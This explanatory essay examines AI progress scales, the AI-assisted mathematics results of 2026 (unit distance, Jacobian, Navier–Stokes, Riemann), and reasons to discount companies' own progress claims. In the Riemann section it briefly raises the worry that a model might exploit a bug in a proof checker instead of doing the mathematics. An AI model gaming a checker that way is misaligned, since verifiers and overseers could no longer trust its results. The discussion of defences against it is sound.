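# From chatbots to AI that innovates: forecasts of the time needed, and how to weigh companies' claims about their progress

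## The five-level scale and what "innovator" means

AI companies regularly announce their progress, and in July 2024 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, showed its staff a five-level scale for describing it. The first level is chatbots, which hold a conversation. The fourth is "innovators", AI that invents or discovers things, and the fifth is AI that does the work of a whole organization. By September 2026 OpenAI had announced that it had reached the second level, that it was entering the third, and that it had an "automated research intern".

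Forecasts of how long the rest will take differ by decades, partly because forecasters disagree about what AI systems can do and partly because "innovation" can mean anything from proving a theorem to running a research program. The companies also mostly define their own milestones and decide when they have met them. The overarching goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is older and vaguer. OpenAI's charter describes it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

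### What OpenAI told its staff

OpenAI's leaders presented the levels at an all-hands meeting on Tuesday, July 9, 2024, and Bloomberg first reported them two days later, according to PYMNTS. Bloomberg's article, republished by NDTV as *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward Human-Level Problem Solving*, relies mostly on an OpenAI spokesperson. Executives and other senior leaders had drawn up the levels. They told employees that the company was at level 1 but "on the cusp" of level 2, and they demonstrated a research project using GPT-4 that OpenAI thought showed some new skills approaching human reasoning.

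Bloomberg also reproduced an OpenAI document that briefly defines each level, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* repeats those definitions. They don't quite match the fuller descriptions in Bloomberg's article.

| Level | OpenAI's document, per Axios | Bloomberg's description, per NDTV |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | "AI with conversational language" | AI that can converse with people |
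| 2. Reasoners | "human-level problem-solving" | Basic problem-solving on a par with someone who has a doctorate and no tools |
| 3. Agents | "systems that can take actions" | AI that can spend several days acting for a user |
| 4. Innovators | "AI that can aid in invention" | AI that can come up with new innovations |
| 5. Organizations | "AI that can do the work of an organization" | The same |

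The fourth row matters most here. Plenty of ordinary software helps people invent things, arguably including a chemist's search engine, but coming up with the innovation is much harder. News outlets differed on which of the two OpenAI meant. Quartz described AI that can help develop new inventions, while The Decoder described AI that "can make new inventions". Reports differed in the same way after Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went through the levels at a T-Mobile event that September. Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024) describes level 4 as AI that can help discover new information, while McKay's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's o1 Models Will Accelerate the Path* describes it as AI "capable of new scientific discoveries". Both are reporters' paraphrases of the same talk, so the difference may come from the reporters rather than Altman.

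None of these reports contains a test, a pass mark or a judge for any level. OpenAI called the scale a work in progress, planned to collect feedback from employees, investors and its board, and said it might adjust the levels. On July 23, 2024, it posted on X that the levels were meant "to help us and stakeholders categorize and track AI progress" and said it would share more soon. It does not appear to have published criteria since.

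When OpenAI announced the scale, Axios warned that AI companies might be "transferring their hand-waving from one set of words to another", since "human-level problem solving" is about as hard to specify as AGI. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI fell on the scale, which never mentions the term. The Decoder equated AGI with level 5, but that was its own interpretation. The omission had some commercial significance because, as Goldman pointed out, OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's license covered only technology from before then. OpenAI could announce that it had reached a level without affecting that license.

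The order of the levels is also a problem. The five descriptions refer to different kinds of things, including how well an AI solves problems, how independently it works, what it produces, and how large an undertaking it can handle. People without doctorates run taxi companies, so it isn't obvious that an AI would have to pass level 2 before it could do a taxi company's work at level 5. It also isn't obvious that an AI must be able to work alone for days before it can invent something.

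### The levels declared so far

These are the main statements OpenAI has made about its place on the scale, or about milestones close to it:

- **July 9, 2024.** OpenAI executives, speaking to staff: level 1, "on the cusp" of level 2.
- **September 18, 2024.** Altman, on o1, a new model that works through a problem before answering: "This move from one to two took a while". Axios understood him to mean that o1 was taking OpenAI to the beginning of level 2. Altman added that level 2 "enables level three relatively quickly".
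- **Early October 2024.** Altman, at DevDay, OpenAI's conference for developers: "we clearly got to level two with O1". The clip survives in the video *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'*.
- **January 23, 2025.** Altman, closing the launch of Operator, an agent that uses a web browser: "the beginning of our step into Agents Level 3 on our tiers". The transcript is GoTranscript's *Introducing Operator* (2025). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted the same day that "2025 is the year of agents", as The Current recorded.
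- **September 6, 2026.** OpenAI, in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026): "According to our measurements, we have now reached the goal" of an automated research intern.
- **September 29, 2026.** Altman, at that year's DevDay: "We now have an AI research intern", as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *'We now have an AI research intern'*.

The level 2 claim quickly became stronger. In mid-September 2024, o1 was said to be bringing OpenAI to the start of the level. About two weeks later, Altman said OpenAI had "clearly" reached it, although the public still had only a preview version of the model. His statement was also informal. He was answering an interview question at an event that OpenAI did not livestream and to which it invited no media, as Simon Willison noted on his blog, and he used the word "roughly" when listing the levels.

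There was no official test of the claim, so listeners had to pick their own. The narrator of the October video thought the claim defensible because, in his view, it had become easier to write a reasoning test that o1 passes and an educated adult fails than the reverse. He also reported that o1-preview scored 7.7% on SciCode, a benchmark of research programming problems, some of them drawn from Nobel-winning work. He set that result aside because he thought SciCode was a better test for level 4 than for level 2. That view is reasonable, but OpenAI had given him nothing to check it against.

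The level 3 claim was more modest, and whether it holds depends on which description of an agent is used. In the launch demonstration, Operator looked for a restaurant table, filled a grocery cart and searched for basketball tickets, pausing for approval before it committed to anything. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary computer operating systems, the underlying model scored 38.1%, against 72.4% for people. Operator took actions, which is enough to count as an agent under the definition in OpenAI's document, but it came nowhere near doing several days of work on a user's behalf, as Bloomberg's article described.

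By 2026 OpenAI was using the term "research intern", which is not one of the five levels. The term comes from two goals that Altman announced in October 2025, to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* (Cawley, 2026). This time OpenAI defined its term. An intern, by its definition, is AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", and some of those tasks would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is more precise than anything in the 2024 scale, although the measurements behind OpenAI's claim to have built an intern are its own. The automated researcher would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026).

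None of the statements above puts a system at level 4. Whether the intern belongs there again depends on how the level is worded. An assistant that carries out well-defined research tasks plausibly aids in invention, and OpenAI could have declared level 4 on that basis, though the stricter wording would have made this much harder to justify.

Meanwhile, statements about AGI had little connection to the scale. Spyglass criticized the line "Welcome to the AGI era", which accompanied the release of OpenAI's Astra model in September 2026, arguing that nothing would change overnight. That same month, TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that OpenAI executives put the company 80% of the way to AGI, with an internal AGI system expected before the end of the year. The two claims are hard to reconcile unless "AGI" means something different in each.

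### Claims, forecasts and thresholds

Some of the confusion clears up if one separates three kinds of statement that often share a page.

"We now have an AI research intern" is a claim about the present, so anyone with the definition, the system and a suitable set of tasks could check it today. "An automated AI researcher by March 2028" is a forecast that we can't check until that date. Until then, the record of similar forecasts is one of the few ways to judge how much to trust it.

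A threshold decision, by contrast, is made under a company's safety policy. Several AI companies have policies that name dangerous capabilities in advance and the measures each one requires, such as tighter security or a halt to deployment. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a comparable policy with a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI says that on August 7, 2026, preliminary evidence that Astra "may have critical cyber capabilities" led it to confine work on the model to research environments with higher security. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analyzed fell by a further 59.2%, though researchers moved most of that capacity to other models.

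Because of the word "may", OpenAI did not have to establish that Astra had the capability before acting, and a cautious company will often act on a fairly small probability. So a crossed threshold is good evidence that a company was worried, but weaker evidence of what its model can do. Altman and Brockman have since proposed extending this approach to the most advanced systems generally. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase.

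Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, similarly distinguishes definitions that describe a system from thresholds that trigger a duty or a contractual right. He proposes asking of any definition who wrote it, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise it. OpenAI wrote its scale, applies it, benefits from progress along it and may change it, and no outsider certifies the results. This makes the scale a poor public standard, although, as Aguilera Briones says, it doesn't make a verdict false.

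The milestone that worries people most is automated AI research, because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones that then help more. If each round makes the next one faster, progress could accelerate sharply, but a shortage of other inputs, such as computing power, would weaken the effect.

OpenAI has treated this prospect as both a goal and a danger. At DevDay in 2024, Altman said an AI materially better than all of OpenAI at AI research "feels like a good milestone". The narrator of *OpenAI: 'We Just Reached Human-level Reasoning'* pointed out that the company's safety framework at the time put fully autonomous AI research in its "critical" category, and that OpenAI had promised not to train models at that level of risk. In its September 2026 post, OpenAI still lists automated research as an aim but concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full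 recursive self-improvement safely.

### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind published a different set of levels eight months before OpenAI's meeting. "Levels of AGI" (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, rates systems separately on performance and generality. Performance is "the depth of an AI system's capabilities", meaning how the system compares with people at a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces both definitions. "Levels of AGI" also has a separate scale for autonomy, or how much people leave the system to do by itself.

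*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarizes how the framework defines its performance levels. A "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everybody. Below these is "Emerging", where the framework put the general-purpose systems of 2024. The framework rates narrow systems separately, so AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, counts as a narrow Virtuoso even though it can do nothing else.

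This improves on a single scale because exceptional performance in one field no longer counts as general ability. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that the scheme treats systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five grades of generality instead, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). Percentiles also require testing people and machines on the same tasks. Google DeepMind's own follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), concedes that existing efforts neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor offer robust comparisons with human performance.

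### Three meanings of "innovation"

Neither ladder settles what an innovator does. People who argue about whether AI can innovate tend to have one of three things in mind.

The narrowest sense is discovery on checkable problems, which means finding a new result whose correctness someone can verify. For example, if a system finds a way to sort a list in fewer steps than any known method, anyone can run the new method and count the steps. Easy checking also helps the system, which can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. Tejal Patwardhan, a research lead at OpenAI, was talking about this kind of innovation when she said at DevDay 2026 that the company's models had helped solve more than 100 mathematics problems that had been open for decades.

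Open-ended research means carrying a project from question to finding when no score defines success. For example, a system might be asked why reading results in a town fell after its schools switched textbooks, a question where a wrong answer could look as tidy as the right one. The system would have to decide which records to trust, find out what else changed that year, choose other towns that make a fair comparison, and judge when it knows enough to stop.

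Independent innovation across fields means choosing worthwhile problems and producing new knowledge or inventions in many areas, including areas that require physical experiments. Such a system might identify the loss of vaccines to broken refrigerators in rural clinics as a problem worth a year's work, develop a vaccine that keeps at room temperature, and take it through laboratory trials. The next year it might choose and solve a problem in battery design.

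Independent innovation across fields requires several abilities, and a system can have some of them early, so the three don't rank neatly as easy, medium and hard. Many fields contain a few problems whose answers are easy to check, so one system might produce new results in number theory, cryptography and protein design within a few months, which would already give it much of the breadth. It might also suggest a problem that chemists agree is worth pursuing. The same system could still get the textbook question wrong by settling on the first plausible explanation. Open-ended research in full requires every stage of a project to be sound, with no automatic check to catch errors.

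OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is mostly open-ended research in a single field, AI. That field is relatively well suited to such work because many experiments run on computers and some results come with a score. A system could meet the goal and still have no way to tell whether a vaccine remains effective after a hot afternoon in a clinic.

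## The case that AI already innovates

OpenAI has not declared level 4, but some people think the mathematics of 2026 amounts to something like it. Bloomberg described the level as AI that can come up with new innovations, and these people argue that a proof of something nobody could prove before fits that description. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs that good mathematicians had failed to find for decades, in at least one case with very little human help. The mathematician Kit Yates thinks we will remember November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the moment AI overtook people in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours" (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

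The argument succeeds for discovery on checkable problems. It is much weaker for open-ended research or independent innovation across fields, because people chose the most famous problems and every answer could be checked.

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did slightly better by changing the grid's spacing. If the spacing is one-fifth of a unit, each interior point has 12 neighbors exactly one unit away instead of 4, because 25 is both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Other spacings give still more neighbors, but the advantage grows very slowly. The total is about *n*^(1 + C/log log *n*), where C is a constant, so the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could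 do fundamentally better.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's conjecture. For infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. Even a value this small contradicts the conjecture, which ruled out any fixed δ above zero.

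The proof treats points as complex numbers, so two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1. Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems, called number fields, and let their degree, a measure of their complexity, increase without limit. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version. Roughly, an arrangement built from a field of a given degree has at most A^f points and at least B^f unit-distance pairs, where f grows with the degree while A and B stay fixed. If B is larger than A, the number of pairs is at least *n*^(log B / log A), and that exponent is above 1. The hard part is keeping A and B fixed as f grows, and for this the proof uses class field towers, infinite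 chains of number fields that number theorists already knew well.

People contributed little to the discovery itself. OpenAI was trying the model on a collection of Erdős problems. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the mathematics "in one shot", and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the exposition. OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training for mathematics.

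Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and nine of them wrote the companion paper. *Beyond the Library* (2026) later presented a 14,831-line version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. This version takes two older theorems as given. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Tim Gowers, one of the nine, wrote that he "would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation" if a person had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Arul Shankar, another of the nine, went further and credited current models with "original ingenious ideas". OpenAI had asked for this commentary, but the mathematicians have reputations to protect, and the proof is public, so others can check it.

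### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that move every point in space to another point, using formulas built only from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks a small region, and you can undo the map near any point where the determinant isn't zero. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, you can undo the whole map.

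In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that this is false. He had found a counterexample using the company's Claude Fable 5 model, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, which takes its title from his post. The map fits on one line:

F(x, y, z) = (y²(3xy+4)(xy+1) + z(xy+1)³, 3xy²(3xy+4) + 3xz(xy+1)² + y, 2x − x³z − 3x²y)

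Its determinant is −2 everywhere. But as the mathematician John Baez (2026) explained in a post, it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Because three points land in the same place, the map can't be undone. Anyone can check those three values by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the result in Isabelle, a proof checker separate from Lean.

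It is harder to tell who did what. According to Ramos and colleagues' summary, the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. That could describe a model that found the formula by itself, or one that did the calculations for an expert who already had a good idea where to look.

### Fluids that blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. For a long time nobody knew whether a smooth flow obeying them could "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite somewhere. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. According to Scientific American, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had proved that blow-up can happen, with the proof certified in Lean.

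Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, alleged that OpenAI took on the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied this. If Buckmaster is right, part of the idea came from people outside the company, so the result would be weaker evidence of independent discovery.

Buckmaster and Alpöge were themselves using AI heavily. Terence Tao, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, called their September work on fluids pushed by an outside force "a remarkable achievement". In the same post, Tao (2026) wrote that the arguments had significant AI input but extended an approach that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had developed. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. Their strategy was to compute an approximate solution numerically and then prove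 that an exact one exists nearby, which Tao (2026) describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* as one of the expected paths to the result.

So the fluid results are good evidence that AI can help experts finish something very hard, but they are less useful for judging what a model would do without the experts.

### The Riemann hypothesis

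Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and mathematicians have a good formula for estimating how many there are below any given point. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the true count is always close to this estimate. Formally, it states that all zeros of the Riemann zeta function (the inputs for which the function equals zero) have real part one-half, apart from a well-understood "trivial" set. Hundreds of published results assume that the hypothesis is true.

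Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that in the company's first attempt, before August 10, a staff member asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to prove the hypothesis, with little guidance. Claude failed, but along the way it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined the work, and Claude and another employee produced a Lean version.

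On November 20 Alpöge released a full proof, made with Claude, that is too long for anyone to read through. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, and the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's account of the work, which credits both him and Claude with a large share. Alpöge came up with the plan to combine two quite different ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the right setting to try it for real. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced" him. His example involves theta lifts, operations that carry highly symmetrical functions from one mathematical setting to another. To study primes up to X, Claude proposed chaining together about √X theta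 lifts, or a thousand for primes up to a million. Alpöge expects mathematicians reading this to "fall out of their chairs".

Reports differ on how long this took. According to Torres's summary, Quanta described months of repeated, expert-guided work. Alpöge's timeline of the main advances runs from October 6 to November 16 and begins with a result that OpenAI had announced. Both are probably right, since Alpöge and Claude had been working together on other problems before then.

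Checking took about a day. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the people who maintain Lean and its main library certify four things:

- Mathlib, the library, already contained a correct statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
- Alpöge's code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
- The theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement and not a subtly easier one. Two independent tools compared them.
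- The proof is valid according to Lean's own kernel (the small program that has the final say) and several checkers that other people wrote.

Using several checkers guards against a bug in any one of them. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, explains in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that by 2026 AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. He had not seen an AI agent try this unless asked to, but he had just written a checker that comes with a proof of its own reliability, and the community used it on Alpöge's code.

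Understanding the proof will take much longer. Tao ranked it the least "digested" of the three big AI-assisted results of November 20. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, so by their definition this one doesn't qualify. I think mathematicians do value that insight and don't have it yet, but Alpöge and Claude still discovered something, because before November we didn't know that the Riemann hypothesis was true.

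### Who chose the problems

People chose the problems behind all the famous results. OpenAI assembled the collection that included the unit distance problem, Mathew prompted the Jacobian question, and mathematicians had wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years. OpenAI ended its May announcement by saying that "people choose the problems that matter".

Some software picks its own targets. *An automated proof that R(B_8,B_10)=37* (2026) introduces AutoMath, a public program that continuously looks for open problems, queues them and chooses which to attempt. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026) describes a search of research papers for open questions that looked narrow enough to attack, and many of the model's proposed solutions survived checking. But these systems choose among questions that mathematicians had already written down, and they mostly look for problems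 they can solve. Deciding that a new question deserves years of work is a different skill. Claude's improved bound in August comes a little closer to that, since nobody had asked for it, although mathematicians had long studied the bound.

### How many attempts failed

Companies rarely publish their failures. Tao raised this in a 2026 lecture, which *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarizes. Outsiders can't work out a success rate without knowing how many problems a company tried, how much it spent and how much its mathematicians helped. OpenAI's May announcement, for instance, doesn't give the number of Erdős problems in its collection.

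A few groups have reported what they attempted as well as what they solved. The First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom also describe, used problems that its contributors had solved but never published.

| Test | Attempted | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Team led by Google DeepMind, January 2026, per Quanta Magazine | 700 conjectures listed as open | 4, plus 9 whose old solutions people had forgotten |
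| Google DeepMind, May 2026, per Adamczewski and Bloom | 353 formal statements of Erdős problems | 9 statements, which fully settled 4 problems beyond dispute |
| First Proof, second round, per Adamczewski and Bloom | 10 unpublished research problems | 7, by at least one of four AI systems |
| *FrontierMath Erdős*, per Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 hard, open Erdős problems | 2, by GPT-6 Astra; none by four other models |

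The success rates on open problems are low, but they can't be compared directly. The 700 conjectures included many obscure ones. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website for Erdős problems, chose the 68 because they looked like the hardest and most interesting left, and a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. The models had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300, and had to write the proof in Lean, so a model could find a correct argument and still fail. Solving two under those conditions is arguably more impressive than solving four of the 700.

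One verified success is enough to show that AI can make an important discovery, even if the failed attempts go unreported. Mathematicians also fail at most of what they try, and those failures don't count against the theorems they prove. But the failures are most of the evidence about whether someone can give an AI a problem and expect it to be solved, which is still usually not the case for hard open problems.

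The Riemann work shows how useful a disclosed failure can be. Claude had failed by early August, then succeeded with Alpöge in November. The improvement could have come from a better model, an expert's guidance, OpenAI's October result or some mixture of these, and the public record doesn't show which. A second attempt by the November model without Alpöge would help a good deal in finding out.

Guidance was much lighter in October, when OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. Torres, citing Quanta, gives the number as 377, most of them from a single prompt, while *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives 706. In mid-November Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, noted that nobody had yet run the full set of Lean tests on many of the results.

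### Whether the methods were new

Alon and colleagues trace the ingredients of the unit distance proof to earlier work. Number theorists had long ago built the necessary towers of fields, and had used similar ones to design codes and pack spheres. An earlier paper by Ellenberg and Venkatesh contains a trick closely related to the model's for producing numbers of absolute value 1. Even the idea of using number fields on the problem was "not altogether new". The model's contribution was to let the degree of the field go to infinity, and to combine the ingredients successfully on a problem where most experts expected the opposite answer. Its argument was also clumsier than necessary. After reading it, Sawin noticed that a single prime number could do the job for which the model had used many.

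You could describe this as a search through known techniques, and the same is true of a lot of good human mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas, and that experts can take a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. A more practical test is whether other people can use the method, and here they could. Within weeks, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture for the real numbers. The conjecture says that a set of numbers must produce either many different sums or many different products. The version for whole numbers remains open.

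AI systems could then repeat the result. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports correct proofs in 7 of 8 independent trials, though people had already shown that the conjecture was false.

It is harder to say whether the other results count as AI innovation. People came up with the approach to the forced fluid equations. The Riemann proof may contain remarkable ideas, and Alpöge plainly thinks it does, but until someone extracts them, nobody can say how much of the 17 million lines is new thinking and how much is known number theory assembled on an enormous scale. Tao (2026) raised a related worry about AI solutions in general in an early September post about the fluid equations, warning that a mostly AI-generated answer could arrive in a form that spoils the problem "as a source of further advances". Mathematicians value such problems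 largely for the ideas they expect to develop while solving them.

### Why mathematics suits AI

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, called the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that it may not carry over to much else. His main reason, given in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026), is that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean, a proof checker, and on Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that people built up over years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. A proof checker can check each step quickly, whereas a biologist may have to wait months for an experiment and then argue about what it means.

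Marcus compares the proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 and led to little outside chess. The comparison seems too harsh for the unit distance result, which came from a general-purpose model, while Deep Blue could only play chess. His point about checking is stronger, and it also applies to neighboring fields. *Bolzano* (2026) reports 3,800 automated attempts on open questions. Four of the confirmed solutions answered questions from papers at a leading conference in theoretical computer science, but those solutions were proofs too.

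OpenAI argues that the same abilities, such as keeping a long argument coherent and connecting distant subjects, will be useful in biology, physics, materials science and medicine. That is plausible, but the proofs can't confirm it, because none of them needed a laboratory experiment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, makes a narrower prediction. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods to work on "anything you can definitely test", and he includes making AI better at building AI. If he is right, systems that remain poor at open-ended work could still speed up the parts of AI research where results can be scored.

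### Whether critics keep moving the bar

People who think AI already innovates can reply that critics said much the same about every earlier advance, and the record since late 2025 partly supports them. In December 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, and his friend Liam Price thought an AI had solved Erdős Problem 333. Within hours another user of Bloom's website found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper, so it was reasonable to suspect that models were only retrieving forgotten answers. But by January 4 the pair had an AI solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one.

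The next doubt was whether the results were important. Bloom thought many of the problems AI had solved were obscure, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. AI then produced the unit distance proof. Daniel Litt, a mathematician who helped verify it, called it "the unique interesting result produced autonomously by AI so far" in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Adamczewski and Bloom now describe the solutions to the unit distance problem and two other well-known Erdős problems as a "watershed moment".

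Yudkowsky argues that AI wasn't just solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it, because people had singled out the Riemann hypothesis in advance, over three decades, as the result to watch for. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035. This is a good answer to the charge that the problem was chosen as a test only after it was solved, but it doesn't settle how much of the work was Alpöge's. The unit distance proof is less famous but is better evidence on that question.

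The objection about checking still stands, because every success in the sequence so far has been a result that someone could verify step by step. More theorems won't answer it, however famous they are. A much better start would be an AI that correctly worked out why a town's reading results fell, without a checker to flag its mistakes.

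## The case for discounting what companies say about themselves

Outsiders could check the mathematical results of 2026 themselves, so it hardly mattered that AI companies had announced most of them. Much of what those companies say about their systems is harder to check. When OpenAI announced its research intern in September, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had also chosen the target, defined it, measured its own progress and graded the result. Gear Live thought the numbers were probably accurate, but it objected that nobody outside OpenAI could confirm them or had any say in what they had to show.

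A company's claims about its progress can be biased even if nobody lies. A company that defines a milestone, chooses the evidence and decides when that evidence is good enough has several reasonable options at each step, and a reason to prefer the flattering one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about safety testing. The people at AI developers who judge whether a system is too risky to release are also trying to improve their models, move quickly and win customers. Outsiders don't share those goals and are less prone to the company's groupthink.

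Overstatement can come from loose definitions, reporting only successes, demonstrations that nobody else can repeat, and the money at stake. Each has at least one good example.

### Loose definitions

By mid-2026 several companies were talking about recursive self-improvement, and they didn't all mean the same thing. According to *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), from METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, everyone agrees that the term refers to feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. But some people use it for any such feedback, and others only for feedback above a certain strength. The loose sense includes an engineer asking a chatbot to fix a bug in training code, while recursive self-improvement in the strict sense might be the start of an intelligence explosion.

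*RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI as writing that it sees "early signs of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in today's systems". That is almost certainly true in the loose sense of RSI, and the words "early signs" make the claim even easier to defend. A reader who knows only the strict sense will get a much more dramatic idea of what OpenAI has seen.

### The Erdős problems that someone had already solved

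The best-known correction of this kind began with a useful discovery. In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, noticed that Problem 339 on Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems looked too easy to be unsolved. He asked ChatGPT, which pointed him to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. Howlett (2026) describes these searches in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*.

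The claim became stronger when it was repeated. Sellke wrote that GPT-5, the model behind ChatGPT, had identified ten problems "listed as open", which was accurate. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, restated this as "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", and added that they had all been open for decades. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* records both versions.

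Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote "This is embarrassing." Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Weil's post disappeared and that OpenAI employees who had spread it apologized.

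It's hard to say how much of this was carelessness. The Decoder reported that Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, knew what GPT-5 had contributed and still used the phrase "found solutions". That can mean working solutions out or looking them up, and most people reading an AI company's announcement will assume that the AI worked them out. The exaggeration was also unnecessary, since Bloom thought GPT-5's ability to search the literature was "already useful and impressive enough".

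The correction came quickly because Weil's claim was about a public list, and Bloom, who kept the list, was on X. If Weil had instead written that GPT-5 made OpenAI's researchers twice as productive, no outsider could have checked the claim and corrected it.

OpenAI was more careful with the unit distance proof seven months later, and Bloom was among the mathematicians who vouched for it, as *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) noted. Other companies have made OpenAI's earlier mistake. *Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* (Howlett, 2026) reports that one of the proofs the startup Axiom Math announced in early 2026 also turned out to be a literature search result.

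### Reporting only successes

A company can also mislead people with true statements if it announces only its successes. In January 2026, The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* described a database of AI attempts on Erdős problems, compiled by the mathematicians Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven. The database showed success rates of 1% to 2%, with most of the successes on easier problems. At that rate, a company that tried 400 problems would have about four to eight solutions to announce.

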